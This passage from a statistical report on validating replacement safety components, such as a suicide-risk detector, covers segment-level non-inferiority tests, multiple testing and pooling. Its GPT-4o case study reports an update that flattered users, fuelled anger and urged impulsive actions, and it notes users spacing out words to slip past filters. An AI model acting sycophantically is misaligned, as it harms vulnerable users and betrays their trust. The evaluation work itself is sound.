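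The performance of existing detectors doesn't determine how many missed cases are tolerable, but it is still relevant to setting a floor. A floor that no detector can reach would leave users with no detector, and a floor based on published performance at least excludes products that are worse than the rest of the field. If a floor of 88% is needed to limit harm and the best available detector catches 80%, the company should publish both numbers and explain which other safeguards will cover the difference.

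### Components built to just clear the floor

Once developers know the floor, they can aim for it. The easiest way to raise sensitivity is to lower the alarm threshold, which may not improve the model. In the sepsis simulation, iteration 9 had a sensitivity of 0.824, up from 0.723 at the start. But the share of patients without sepsis who set off an alarm more than doubled, from 6.7% to 14.4%. A strict enough floor on specificity prevents developers from meeting the sensitivity floor this way.

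Some floors are so weak that a useless component would pass. Afdideh and colleagues also required a negative predictive value of at least 0.90, meaning that at least 90% of the patients who don't set off the alarm must be free of sepsis. When 8.8% of patients have sepsis, a model that never raises an alarm passes with 91.2%. A team can find such floors by checking whether a model that flags nobody, or one that flags everybody, would pass.

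Repeated attempts also weaken a floor. Suppose a team submits 20 versions that all catch exactly 80% of at-risk messages, and tests each on fresh messages. If each version has a 2.5% chance of clearing the 80% floor, the chance that at least one clears it is about 40%. If the team reuses the same messages instead, developers gradually learn which ones their detector misses and fix those without improving it elsewhere. The National Academies recommend a separate verification team that collects its own test data. That team should also count the attempts and demand stronger evidence after each failure.

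A replacement that truly clears the floor can still make things worse if the developers treat the floor as the goal. A company whose incumbent catches 90% could switch to a cheaper detector that catches 83% and still clear a floor of 80%, but it would miss 700 more of every 10,000 at-risk messages. A margin would block that switch. Rail safety has another remedy, the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which depends on whether a further reduction would be worth its cost. A developer who can cheaply raise the catch rate from 83% to 90% would have to do so under that principle, even though 83% already clears the floor.

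## How can a better average hide a serious loss?

In the suicide-risk example, the candidate catches more messages than the incumbent and passes a non-inferiority test even with a margin of zero. But the test uses an aggregate metric, which is one score averaged over all 10,000 test messages. The company can also split the messages into segments, which are defined parts of the test set, such as the messages in one language or from one age group.

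| Segment | Messages | Incumbent catches | Candidate catches | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking adults | 8,000 | 7,280 (91.0%) | 7,480 (93.5%) | +2.5 |
| English-speaking teenagers | 1,500 | 1,320 (88.0%) | 1,335 (89.0%) | +1.0 |
| Spanish speakers | 500 | 400 (80.0%) | 325 (65.0%) | −15.0 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 (90.0%) | 9,140 (91.4%) | +1.4 |

The candidate misses 175 of the 500 messages from Spanish speakers, while the incumbent misses 100. That increase is too large to be chance, and it affects the people the incumbent already protected least. An 80% floor wouldn't reveal the problem either if the company applied it only to the candidate's average, which is 91.4%.

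### Small segments

The change in the average is a weighted sum of the changes in the segments. Each segment's weight w is its share of the test cases, and d is the change in its catch rate:

average change = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ = 0.80 × 2.5 + 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.05 × (−15) = +1.4 points

The 15-point loss for Spanish speakers lowers the average by only 0.75 points, while gains in the two English-speaking segments raise it by 2.15. The average would fall only if the Spanish loss exceeded 43 points, which would leave the candidate catching less than 37% of the Spanish messages. Even if the candidate missed every Spanish message, the average would fall by only 1.85 points, and the candidate would pass a 3-point margin in a test of 10,000 messages.

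If nothing else changes, a margin of m on the average allows a segment with weight w to lose almost m/w, ignoring sampling error. With a 1-point margin, a segment that makes up 5% of the test could lose almost 20 points, and one that makes up 1% could lose nearly all its protection.

Medical imaging has real examples, although they come from studies of single models rather than replacements. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that looks for hip fractures in X-rays. The model caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. A hospital that knew only the overall figure would expect the model to miss about 1 fracture in 50, but it missed 1 in 10 of the subtle fractures, which doctors are also likely to overlook.

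A better average can hide a loss in a large segment if the other segments gain enough. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 sets of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a set only if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries. Replacing Claude Sonnet 5.5 with Gemini 4 Hydrogen would raise the share of sets answered perfectly from 67.6% to 68.9%, but on the vision sets, which are more than a third of the total, the share would fall from 55.7% to 47.9%. With only 51 vision sets, that drop could be chance, but a team looking only at the overall score would have no reason to check for it.

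### A test unlike the service

The weights in the sum come from the test set, and the real service may have a different mix of users. Suppose Spanish speakers send 20% of the at-risk messages in service instead of 5%, and the rest divide between adults and teenagers as in the test. The average change is then 0.674 × 2.5 + 0.126 × 1.0 − 0.20 × 15, or −1.2 points, so the candidate would be worse on average in service despite its better average in the test. The gain disappears once Spanish speakers send about 13% of the at-risk messages.

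If the company knows the true shares, it can recalculate the average with them. It can't estimate the shares from the incumbent's alerts, because the incumbent misses more of the Spanish messages, so its alerts undercount them.

Cases that a test leaves out have zero weight in its score, so a loss on them can't affect it. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) compared successive versions of a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining raised its accuracy on a standard benchmark from 46% to 73%. They then inserted extra spaces into the text, which shouldn't change the answer, and looked at the 7,513 examples that both versions had originally got right. The old version still got 69% of these right, while the new version got only 45%.

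The old version was so inaccurate that the update may have been worthwhile anyway. But the loss would matter a lot in a safety filter, because people sometimes space out their words to get past the filter. Hossain and colleagues found 16 such regressions over three updates, most after distillation and only one after quantization.

### Misses that do unequal harm

An average counts every miss equally, even if some misses are much more dangerous. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the same ranking measure as in the sepsis simulation, was 0.87. Some patients already had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for these patients but only 0.77 for those without a drain.

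The model was much worse at finding untreated collapsed lungs, which can kill, than those already treated with a chest drain, which are usually harmless. This was probably because it had partly learned to recognise the drain. Patients with drains also made up 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test, which did not match the intended use, since doctors have little need for software that finds a condition someone is already treating.

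In the suicide-risk example, the candidate catches 215 more messages from English speakers and 75 fewer from Spanish speakers. If a missed Spanish message does at least three times as much harm as a missed English one, the replacement does more harm than good. That could happen if the company's human moderators mostly read English. Suppose other safeguards catch 70% of the English messages that the detector misses but only 10% of the Spanish ones. The replacement would then get help for about 65 more English messages but leave about 68 more Spanish messages without help.

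Zhang and colleagues also write the value of an update as a weighted sum of segment changes, but the team declares the weights in advance and could use them to count dangerous misses more heavily. This corrects the total but doesn't settle whether one group's gain can justify another's loss. If all misses are equally harmful, the candidate gets help to more people than it fails, and someone who cares only about the total should prefer it. The objection is that Spanish speakers lose a lot of protection and get nothing in return. With any positive weights, a big enough gain for English speakers can offset any loss for Spanish speakers. Zhang and colleagues therefore also limit the loss in each segment separately.

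### Losses that cancel within a segment

The 1-point gain for English-speaking teenagers is also an average. The net increase of 15 catches could come from 15 new catches and no new misses, or from 60 new catches and 45 new misses. If all 45 new misses were in a group of 150 slang messages, the candidate would be 30 points worse on slang even though the segment as a whole improved.

An update to a malware detector can raise average accuracy and still let through malicious software that the old version stopped. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues give this example in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024). In their experiments with image classifiers, newer models resisted more attacks overall, but attackers could fool them on some images where attacks on the older model had failed.

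A high average can also hide a few cases that a model gets wrong repeatedly. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got only 86% of the 16-answer sets entirely right. Part of this drop occurs because one mistake spoils a set. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions.

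In one set of four spatial reasoning variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it in 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three in only 11 of 324 tries combined. Dividing the results by type of task wouldn't have exposed this, since all four variants test the same skill. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so mistakes are probably less common in ordinary use.

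### Segments that nobody has labelled

A team can break down results only by characteristics that someone has recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for important subgroups that the labels don't distinguish, and they tried three ways to find them.

One way to find a hidden subgroup is to have experts label finer categories in advance, as with the subtle hip fractures. This can't reveal a subgroup that the experts didn't think of. Another way is to review the model's mistakes and look for a pattern. A radiologist who did this noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed had no chest drain. But a reviewer may overlook a dangerous type of mistake if it is very rare.

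The remaining method is to have software group cases that the model represents similarly, then compare error rates between the groups. This worked for collapsed lungs, where only 17% of the cases in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. It failed on X-rays of arms and hands. The model did much better on images that showed metal implants, but implants were about equally common in the two groups (29% and 26%).

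Later research suggests a reason for such failures. Training tends to make a neural network less sensitive to irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), this makes it hard to find the affected images by grouping them according to the network's internal representation. Hospital records may not help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the subgroups that matter clinically don't always match the data developers have. Similarly, the chat company may know a user's language and age, but probably not whether the user writes in slang or jokes about wanting to die.

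### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, the candidate scores higher overall but lower in every segment. In the invented table below, the company moves live traffic from the incumbent to the candidate, starting with messages that are easy to classify. Each version has handled 1,000 at-risk messages.

| Messages | Incumbent catches | Candidate catches | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | −5 |
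| Veiled | 560 of 800 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | −10 |
| All | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | +9 |

The candidate is worse at both kinds of message, but its average is 9 points higher because 80% of its messages were blatant, compared with 20% of the incumbent's. Blatant messages are easier, so increasing their share by 60 percentage points raises the average by 0.6 × (95 − 70), or 15 points. The candidate's losses on the two kinds of message, weighted by its own mix, lower the average by 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 points.

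Simpson's paradox differs from a loss in a small segment. English speakers gain from the suicide-risk candidate, and in the average, their gain outweighs the loss for Spanish speakers. In Simpson's paradox, no segment gains, and the candidate's average looks better only because the two versions faced different mixes of cases. The company's paired test rules this out because both versions run on the same 10,000 messages. Each segment has the same weight for both, so a candidate that is worse in every segment must also be worse on average. The paradox becomes a risk again if the company compares catch rates from before and after a launch, or gives the two versions different kinds of traffic. Splitting live traffic at random avoids most of that risk.

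### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fuelled users' anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health.

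GPT-4o is a whole chat model rather than a safety component, but OpenAI approved the update much as a company might approve a new detector. The updated model generally did well on sets of test questions. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the ratings and launched the update. None of the pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy.

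Splitting the ratings by segment might not have revealed the harm. People who want to hear that their anger is justified may give a thumbs-up to an answer that makes things worse for them. Ratings could then rise even among the worst-affected users, and only a separate measure of sycophancy or harm would show the problem.

In a service this large, an average can also miss serious harm to many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly users. If the update had seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 of them, that would have been 50,000 people, but the average rating would hardly have changed even if they had all given a thumbs-down. The case is strong evidence that good averages can accompany a harmful change, but much weaker evidence that a particular group bore the harm, because OpenAI published no breakdown by type of user. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over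 behaviour problems even when user ratings are good.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove past it while its red lights were still flashing. This behavior is a regression only if earlier software didn't have the same fault.

Waymo's cars sometimes moved off while waiting for a school bus, a behaviour that "only manifested" with the software release of 20 August 2025, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and the software then sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the way. Waymo traced 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and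 knew of no collisions. It had installed corrected software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

A fault like this barely shows up in overall figures. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time. Waymo had deployed the August release widely by mid-September, so the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles before the fix was complete, or 1.5 million per citation. The fault caused no crashes, so it would not have appeared in the crash rate.

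Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure compares Waymo with human drivers over all kinds of driving, so it can't show whether the August release handled school buses worse than the previous one. Waymo's filing includes no test results from before the release. The case therefore shows that a system with a good overall record can have a serious fault in one situation, but it doesn't show that a good average led Waymo to approve the release.

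The August release also cannot account for every incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

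In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the new software was fully installed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. Possible causes include an incomplete fix, older weaknesses in the software and more mistakes by remote staff.

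## How should the replacement be tested segment by segment?

The company has to test non-inferiority separately in each segment to catch a loss like the one among Spanish speakers, and approve the candidate only if it passes every test. Of the 500 Spanish messages, the candidate newly catches 15 and newly misses 90, so churn is 21% and the change is −15 points. The standard error is √((0.21 − 0.15²)/500), or 1.9 points. The 95% interval is therefore about −19 to −11 points, so the candidate fails in this segment at any margin up to 18 points.

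*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler rule for software built on language models. The rule rejects an update that scores below a threshold, such as the previous version's score, in any segment of the test set. Using the previous version's score with no allowance for chance is far too strict. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would score lower in about half the segments by luck, so with ten independent segments it would pass about once in 1,000 attempts. A margin and a confidence bound avoid this problem if each segment has enough cases.

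### Choosing the segments

The company has to define its segments before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it could respond to the Spanish failure by merging those 500 messages with the 8,000 from English-speaking adults, which would turn a 15-point loss into a 1.5-point gain.

Segments can be chosen by hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is what happens if the detector misses a case. Messages that mention a method or a time deserve their own segment because a miss leaves little time to help. Exposure is how often a kind of case occurs in the real service. As for vulnerability, teenagers may be at greater risk, and Spanish speakers have less protection from other safeguards if the human moderators mostly read English.

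Segments based on past incidents are the easiest to defend, because the failure has already happened. After Waymo's recall, every later release should be tested on stopped school buses as a separate segment, even though they make up a tiny share of driving. A rare case can be worth its own segment if a miss would be severe enough.

Segments can also be too broad. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a method for finding groups of errors in image classifiers, gives the example of blond men in photographs of faces. Young blond men and blond men with rosy cheeks may be distinct subgroups with different problems, and testing all blond men as one segment would hide those differences.

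But each additional segment is another test that a good candidate might fail by chance. Drug trials that measure many outcomes have the same problem. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) separates the outcomes that decide whether a drug works from exploratory ones, which need no statistical correction because they generally don't support conclusions. A software team could likewise keep a short list of segments that every candidate must pass and a longer list that it only monitors. The team would test further after a bad result on the longer list, but wouldn't base any claim on a good one. Someone outside the development team should write the short list, since developers benefit from having few, broad segments.

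### Overlapping segments

If the company defines segments by language and by age, a message from a Spanish-speaking teenager belongs to two of them. The candidate could pass the tests for Spanish speakers and for teenagers and still be much worse than the current component for Spanish-speaking teenagers.

Testing every combination would reveal this, but the number of messages in each combination shrinks quickly. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) points out that groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as race, sex and age, are often tiny. If teenagers send the same share of the at-risk messages in Spanish as in English, only about 80 of the 500 Spanish messages come from them. At 21% churn, 80 messages support a margin of about 13 points. The company would have to collect messages specifically for that combination to test it.

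### Searching for unknown segments

Some segments will be missing from the list because nobody thought of them. To find them, a team replacing a component needs to compare the old and new components and look for groups with unusually many cases that the old one caught and the new one misses. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for differences between two language models in this way, whereas the grouping method that worked for collapsed lungs looked only for one model's mistakes.

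A search also produces false leads. If a team examines 100 groups and the candidate is no worse in any of them, about five will still look significantly worse at a 5% error rate. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure for filtering these out:

1. Divide the test cases into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. In the discovery set, take a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compare the model's error rate with and without each property.
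3. Shuffle the yes-or-no labels among the cases to see how large a difference chance alone produces, and keep only the properties that stand out.
4. Report a property only if the difference in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

One test of the procedure used 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to look up codes in linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when the lookup chain was long and 7.5% when it was short. The procedure confirmed six patterns, five of which were versions of this tendency to make more errors on longer chains. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks.

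If the procedure finds no patterns, that is weak evidence that none exist. In simulations with 115 to 160 cases, it confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. Its confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was 36 to 47 points. When there were no real patterns, the procedure still reported one in up to 8.5% of simulated audits, compared with at most 1.6% for a standard statistical correction followed by the same holdout check. A company with 10,000 messages could detect much smaller differences, but it should still use fresh messages to confirm anything it finds. Any confirmed group is then added to the list of segments that candidates must pass.

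Muse and colleagues call automated slicing an open research problem. Their system also predicts which slices an update is most likely to have damaged, based on a few representative cases from each. On software-repair tasks, it ranked the damaged slices better than random ordering. This ranking can help a team decide what to test first, but a safety component still has to pass on the low-ranked slices.

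### Passing every segment needs no correction

When a candidate has to pass in every segment, the test in each segment doesn't need to be made stricter to account for the number of tests. Teams that run many tests usually do have to make each one stricter, because every test is another chance of a lucky result.

A candidate is unacceptable if its true loss is at least as large as the margin in any segment. Suppose this is the case for Spanish speakers, for example. The company will release the candidate only if it passes the test in every segment, and the Spanish test passes a candidate with so large a loss at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the other tests cannot make release more likely. The chance of releasing an unacceptable candidate is therefore at most 5%, however many segments there are.

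Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The argument doesn't require results in different segments to be independent, so it also works when segments overlap. The test doesn't protect segments that are missing from the list.

The same reasoning applies to different measures. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) requires image-generation models to be non-inferior on two benchmarks at once, without correcting for multiple tests. The company can therefore also test its limit on false alarms and the overall average at the same 5% error rate. It needs to test the average because a candidate 1.5 points worse in every segment could pass every 2-point test.

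An unnecessary correction for multiple tests blocks good candidates. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that was slightly better than the incumbent in all eight segments, with 512 cases in each. It passed 69% of the time at the ordinary error rate, but only 16% of the time when they divided the error rate by eight.

### Claims about individual segments

A correction is necessary when the company wants to make a claim about a particular segment, such as that the candidate is acceptable for teenagers, or to release the candidate only in the segments where it passes. Suppose the candidate is unacceptable in all ten segments and the tests are independent, each run at the 5% level. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. In a similar calculation in FDA's guidance, testing ten outcomes at the agency's usual 2.5% level produces at least one false success about 22% of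 the time.

The simplest correction is to divide the error rate by the number of segments, so that each of the ten tests has an error rate of 0.5%. Balachandran uses this correction for verdicts on individual segments. In 72 audits with eight segments each, the procedure found 89% of the segments where the update had been deliberately made worse, and it wrongly flagged three others.

Division is stricter than necessary when segments overlap, because their results tend to be wrong together. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) handles overlapping patient groups by randomly resampling patients from the data 2,000 times and recalculating every group's result each time. A patient who belongs to three groups affects all three results at once, so the correction accounts for the overlap.

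Some release rules need a multiple-testing correction for only some of their tests. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify evaluates product changes. One version of its rule requires a clear improvement on at least one success metric and non-inferiority on every guardrail metric (a measure that must not get much worse). The rule divides the error rate among the success metrics, because improvement on any one of them is enough, but not among the guardrails.

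### Choosing among many candidates

Each additional candidate also increases the chance that an unacceptable one passes by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the margin allowed. A team that released any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the test's error rate by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated results were independent, whereas real candidates are often near-copies that pass or fail together, so the problem would usually be less extreme.

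This correction depends only on the number of candidates, so a team with 100 candidates and 32 segments divides its error rate by 100, not by 3,200. According to the planning formula, the stricter error rate requires about 2.8 times as many cases for the same power.

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to avoid that drawback. One is to fix an order in advance, test the candidates one after another at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The team can then release an unacceptable candidate only if the first unacceptable one in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a good candidate never gets tested if a worse one ahead of it fails.

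Developers can instead search for candidates on separate development data, choose one, and test it once on fresh cases. This is usually better because they can try as many ideas as they like without weakening the final test. If the candidate fails, a repaired version needs new test data.

### The price in power

Requiring a pass in every segment keeps bad candidates out, but it also rejects more good ones. If a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes two of them 64% of the time and all ten of ten about 11% of the time. Zhang and colleagues simulated a candidate that was slightly better than the incumbent in every segment, so it should always have passed. How often it did pass depended on the amount of data.

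| Cases per segment | Passes with 1 segment | Passes with 8 segments | Passes with 32 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The loss of power is smaller when results in different segments rise and fall together. With 32 segments of 512 cases, the candidate's chance of passing rose from 24% to 96% when the segments shared all their random variation.

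Schultzberg and colleagues recommend dividing the allowed chance of wrongly failing a good candidate by the number of tests. For 80% power over ten segments, each test then needs 98% power, which takes about 2.2 times as many cases per segment. Loosening the error rate to 6% or 7% would require fewer cases, but FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence on each outcome that matters.

The Spanish segment needs an especially large sample because its churn is so high. If the candidate were as good as the current component for Spanish speakers, the company would need about 3,250 of their messages for 80% power at a 2-point margin. With the 500 it has, the candidate would pass only 25% of the time, and reaching 80% power would require widening the margin to about 5 points. For an 80% chance of passing in all three segments, with the 20% chance of failure divided equally among them,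 the company would need about 5,200 Spanish messages.

Zhang and colleagues treated each of the ten digits as a segment with a 3-point margin in their digit-recognition experiment, and every candidate failed. Their confidence bound made no assumption about churn, so it allowed for the two versions disagreeing on every image. With about 36 test images per digit, the bound was 41 points below the measured change. A candidate would have needed a measured gain of about 38 points to pass, which is impossible when the incumbent is already right more than 90% of the time.

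In a second experiment, further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the candidates proposed for release still failed every time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that just bringing the uncertainty below 3 points would take about 6,658 images per digit, while the whole dataset has only 1,797 images. With a bound that accounts for churn, the planning formula gives about 340 per digit at 5% churn, which is still nearly ten times what they had.

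### Collecting more cases from small segments

The most reliable remedy is to collect more cases from the small segments. If the service receives 100,000 at-risk messages a year and 5% are in Spanish, collecting 3,250 Spanish ones would take almost eight months, even if the company found every one. Balachandran proposes having people read only the messages on which the two detectors disagree, which would reduce the labelling but not the time needed to collect the messages.

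This remedy assumes that the extra messages are typical of what Spanish speakers write and come from many people. If the company took them only from the incumbent's alerts, the test would leave out every message the incumbent misses, and so could not show whether the candidate catches any of them. Translating English messages would be quick, but it would mostly test how the candidate handles translated English. The company also has to weight the segments by their real shares when it calculates the overall average, because Spanish messages would be overrepresented in the test.

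If the candidate is better, the people it would have helped go without it while the company collects messages. But if the company stops early, Spanish speakers may suffer a loss that the test was too small to rule out.

### Pooling estimates across segments

Another remedy is pooling, or shrinkage, which moves each segment's estimate toward the overall average. Khodak and colleagues describe the two extremes. A separate average for each group is correct on average but noisy when the group is small. A single average for everyone is much more stable but biased unless all groups are the same. Pooling is a compromise:

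pooled estimate = w × segment's own estimate + (1 − w) × overall estimate

Here w = τ²/(τ² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of the segment's own estimate and τ is the typical difference between a segment's true change and the overall change. A segment's estimate gets little weight if it is noisy or if the analyst assumes that segments hardly differ.

That assumption can change the test's result. Suppose the company had only 100 Spanish messages, with 3 newly caught and 18 newly missed, and treated the overall gain of 1.4 points as exact.

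| Assumed typical difference between segments | Estimated change (points) | Lower 95% bound | Passes a 2-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | −15.0 | −22.1 | no |
| 5 points | −8.0 | −13.4 | no |
| 2 points | −1.5 | −4.5 | no |
| 1 point | +0.6 | −1.0 | yes |

Under the strongest pooling assumption, a measured loss of 15 points becomes a small estimated gain, and the candidate passes. The actual 500 messages would outweigh even that assumption and put the lower bound at about −3.5 points.

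There is good evidence that pooling improves estimates on average. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on simulated drug trials. Pooled estimates had smaller average squared errors than separate ones in every scenario and were more efficient at identifying a subgroup that the drug didn't help. Models that pooled across all subgroups at once had smaller errors than models that handled one characteristic at a time, but they had slightly larger bias and less reliable intervals.

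A good average result can hide a large error for an unusual group. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) states that more bias is expected in subgroups whose true effect differs from the overall one. In the extreme case, complete pooling, the overall estimate replaces the group's own. According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), this reduces the expected squared error only if the group's true value is less than one standard error from the overall value. If the true change for Spanish speakers is −15 points and the overall change is +1.4, complete pooling would help only if there were fewer than seven Spanish messages.

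Simulations can also make pooling look better than it is. In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), which estimates educational test results, heavy pooling gave an average error of 6.8 points for groups of three or fewer, compared with 19.3 for a method that borrows mainly from similar groups. The paper attributes the difference largely to the simulation's design, which placed those groups' true values near the overall average.

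Wolbers and colleagues note that pooling assumes nobody has reason, before seeing the data, to expect a larger difference in one group than in another. A safety team often has such a reason. For example, it may have chosen the Spanish segment because developers trained the candidate mostly on English. Wolbers and colleagues suggest leaving a group unpooled when there is a strong reason to expect it to differ. They also use a form of pooling that shrinks small differences heavily but lets a few large ones remain.

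Khodak and colleagues suggest borrowing results from other organisations that use the same model. In their tests, adding data from just one other organisation improved the estimates. If a supplier sells the detector to several chat services, for example, the services could share summary results for Spanish speakers without exchanging private messages. This is more promising than borrowing from English speakers, but it assumes that Spanish speakers on different services write similarly.

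Pooling is useful for deciding which segments need more data, but it is a poor basis for approving a safety component because its errors affect the people who differ most from the majority.

### Wider margins for small segments

The company could instead accept a 5-point margin for Spanish speakers, which its 500 Spanish messages are enough to test, and keep 2 points for everyone else. The best argument for this is the total number of people affected. At the volumes above, a 5-point loss would mean 250 extra missed Spanish messages a year, while a 2-point loss among English-speaking adults would mean 1,600.

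But each Spanish speaker would face two and a half times the permitted loss, and the incumbent already misses 20% of their messages, compared with 9% for English-speaking adults. The company would be treating this extra risk as acceptable only because it had collected fewer of their messages. A wider margin would be easier to defend if Spanish speakers gained something from the replacement that English speakers did not, such as much faster help, and if their representatives agreed to the margin.

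### Falling back on the incumbent

If none of these remedies provides enough evidence, the company can keep the incumbent, provided it is still available and meets the floor in every segment. The incumbent's measured catch rate for Spanish speakers is exactly 80%, so it hasn't been shown to clear an 80% floor.

In the example, falling back to the incumbent for everyone would prevent about 750 extra misses a year among Spanish speakers, but it would also give up about 2,150 additional catches among English speakers. Running the candidate for English and the incumbent for Spanish could avoid both problems if the service identifies languages reliably and the company adjusts its statistical tests for making a separate claim about each segment.

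A fallback is also likely to recur unless the company collects more data. The next candidate will be tested on the same 500 Spanish messages and will probably fail even if it is as good as the incumbent. Whenever the company falls back because a segment was too small, it should set a budget and a deadline for collecting more messages from that segment.

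## What if the effect depends on the segment or on the rest of the system?

Replacing the detector helps English speakers and harms Spanish speakers. Statisticians call a difference in effects like this an interaction. There is also an interaction if the effect of a new detector depends on the alert threshold, other software or the people who respond to the alerts. Running both detectors on stored messages can reveal an interaction with language, but it can't show how responders will cope with the new alerts.

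### A difference of differences

The interaction contrast is the change in catch rate in one segment minus the change in another:

contrast = change for Spanish speakers − change for English speakers = −15.0 − 2.3 = −17.3 points

The 2.3-point gain is for all 9,500 English messages, from both adults and teenagers. The two segments contain different messages, so their variances add. The standard errors are 1.94 points for Spanish and 0.28 for English, which gives a standard error of √(1.94² + 0.28²), or 1.96 points, for the contrast. Its 95% interval is about −21 to −13 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 500 Spanish messages, so testing more English ones would hardly narrow the interval.

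The contrast tests for an interaction by comparing the effects in the two segments directly. People often check instead whether the effect is statistically significant in each segment, a practice that *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against. An effect that is significant in one group of patients but not in another may be the same in both, because the second group may be too small for the effect to reach significance.

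Some interactions depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose a candidate halves the miss rate for both groups, from 20% to 10% for Spanish speakers and from 10% to 5% for English speakers. There is an interaction in percentage points, because the rate falls by 10 points for Spanish speakers and 5 for English speakers, but there is none in proportional terms. Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues (2016), in *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, note that a treatment that works equally well in all groups on one scale must differ between groups on at least one other. A team should therefore choose the scale before the test. As with margins, percentage points reflect the number of people affected.

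### Effects that change sign

An interaction is quantitative if the effects have the same direction but different sizes, and qualitative if the replacement helps some segments and harms others. A qualitative interaction doesn't depend on the scale used to measure the effects. The candidate has a qualitative interaction because it reduces misses among English speakers from 900 to 685 but raises them among Spanish speakers from 100 to 175.

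Apparent sign changes are common in small segments. Tanniou and colleagues describe a calculation for a drug that helps everyone equally and has shown a significant benefit overall. If researchers look at 15 subgroups, there is still about a 27% chance the drug will appear harmful in at least one.

The statisticians Gail and Simon developed a test in 1985 to distinguish real sign changes from apparent ones. Its null hypothesis is that no two segments have effects in opposite directions. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives the formulas, which amount to four steps:

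1. Divide each segment's change by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for the segments that gained, and separately for the segments that lost.
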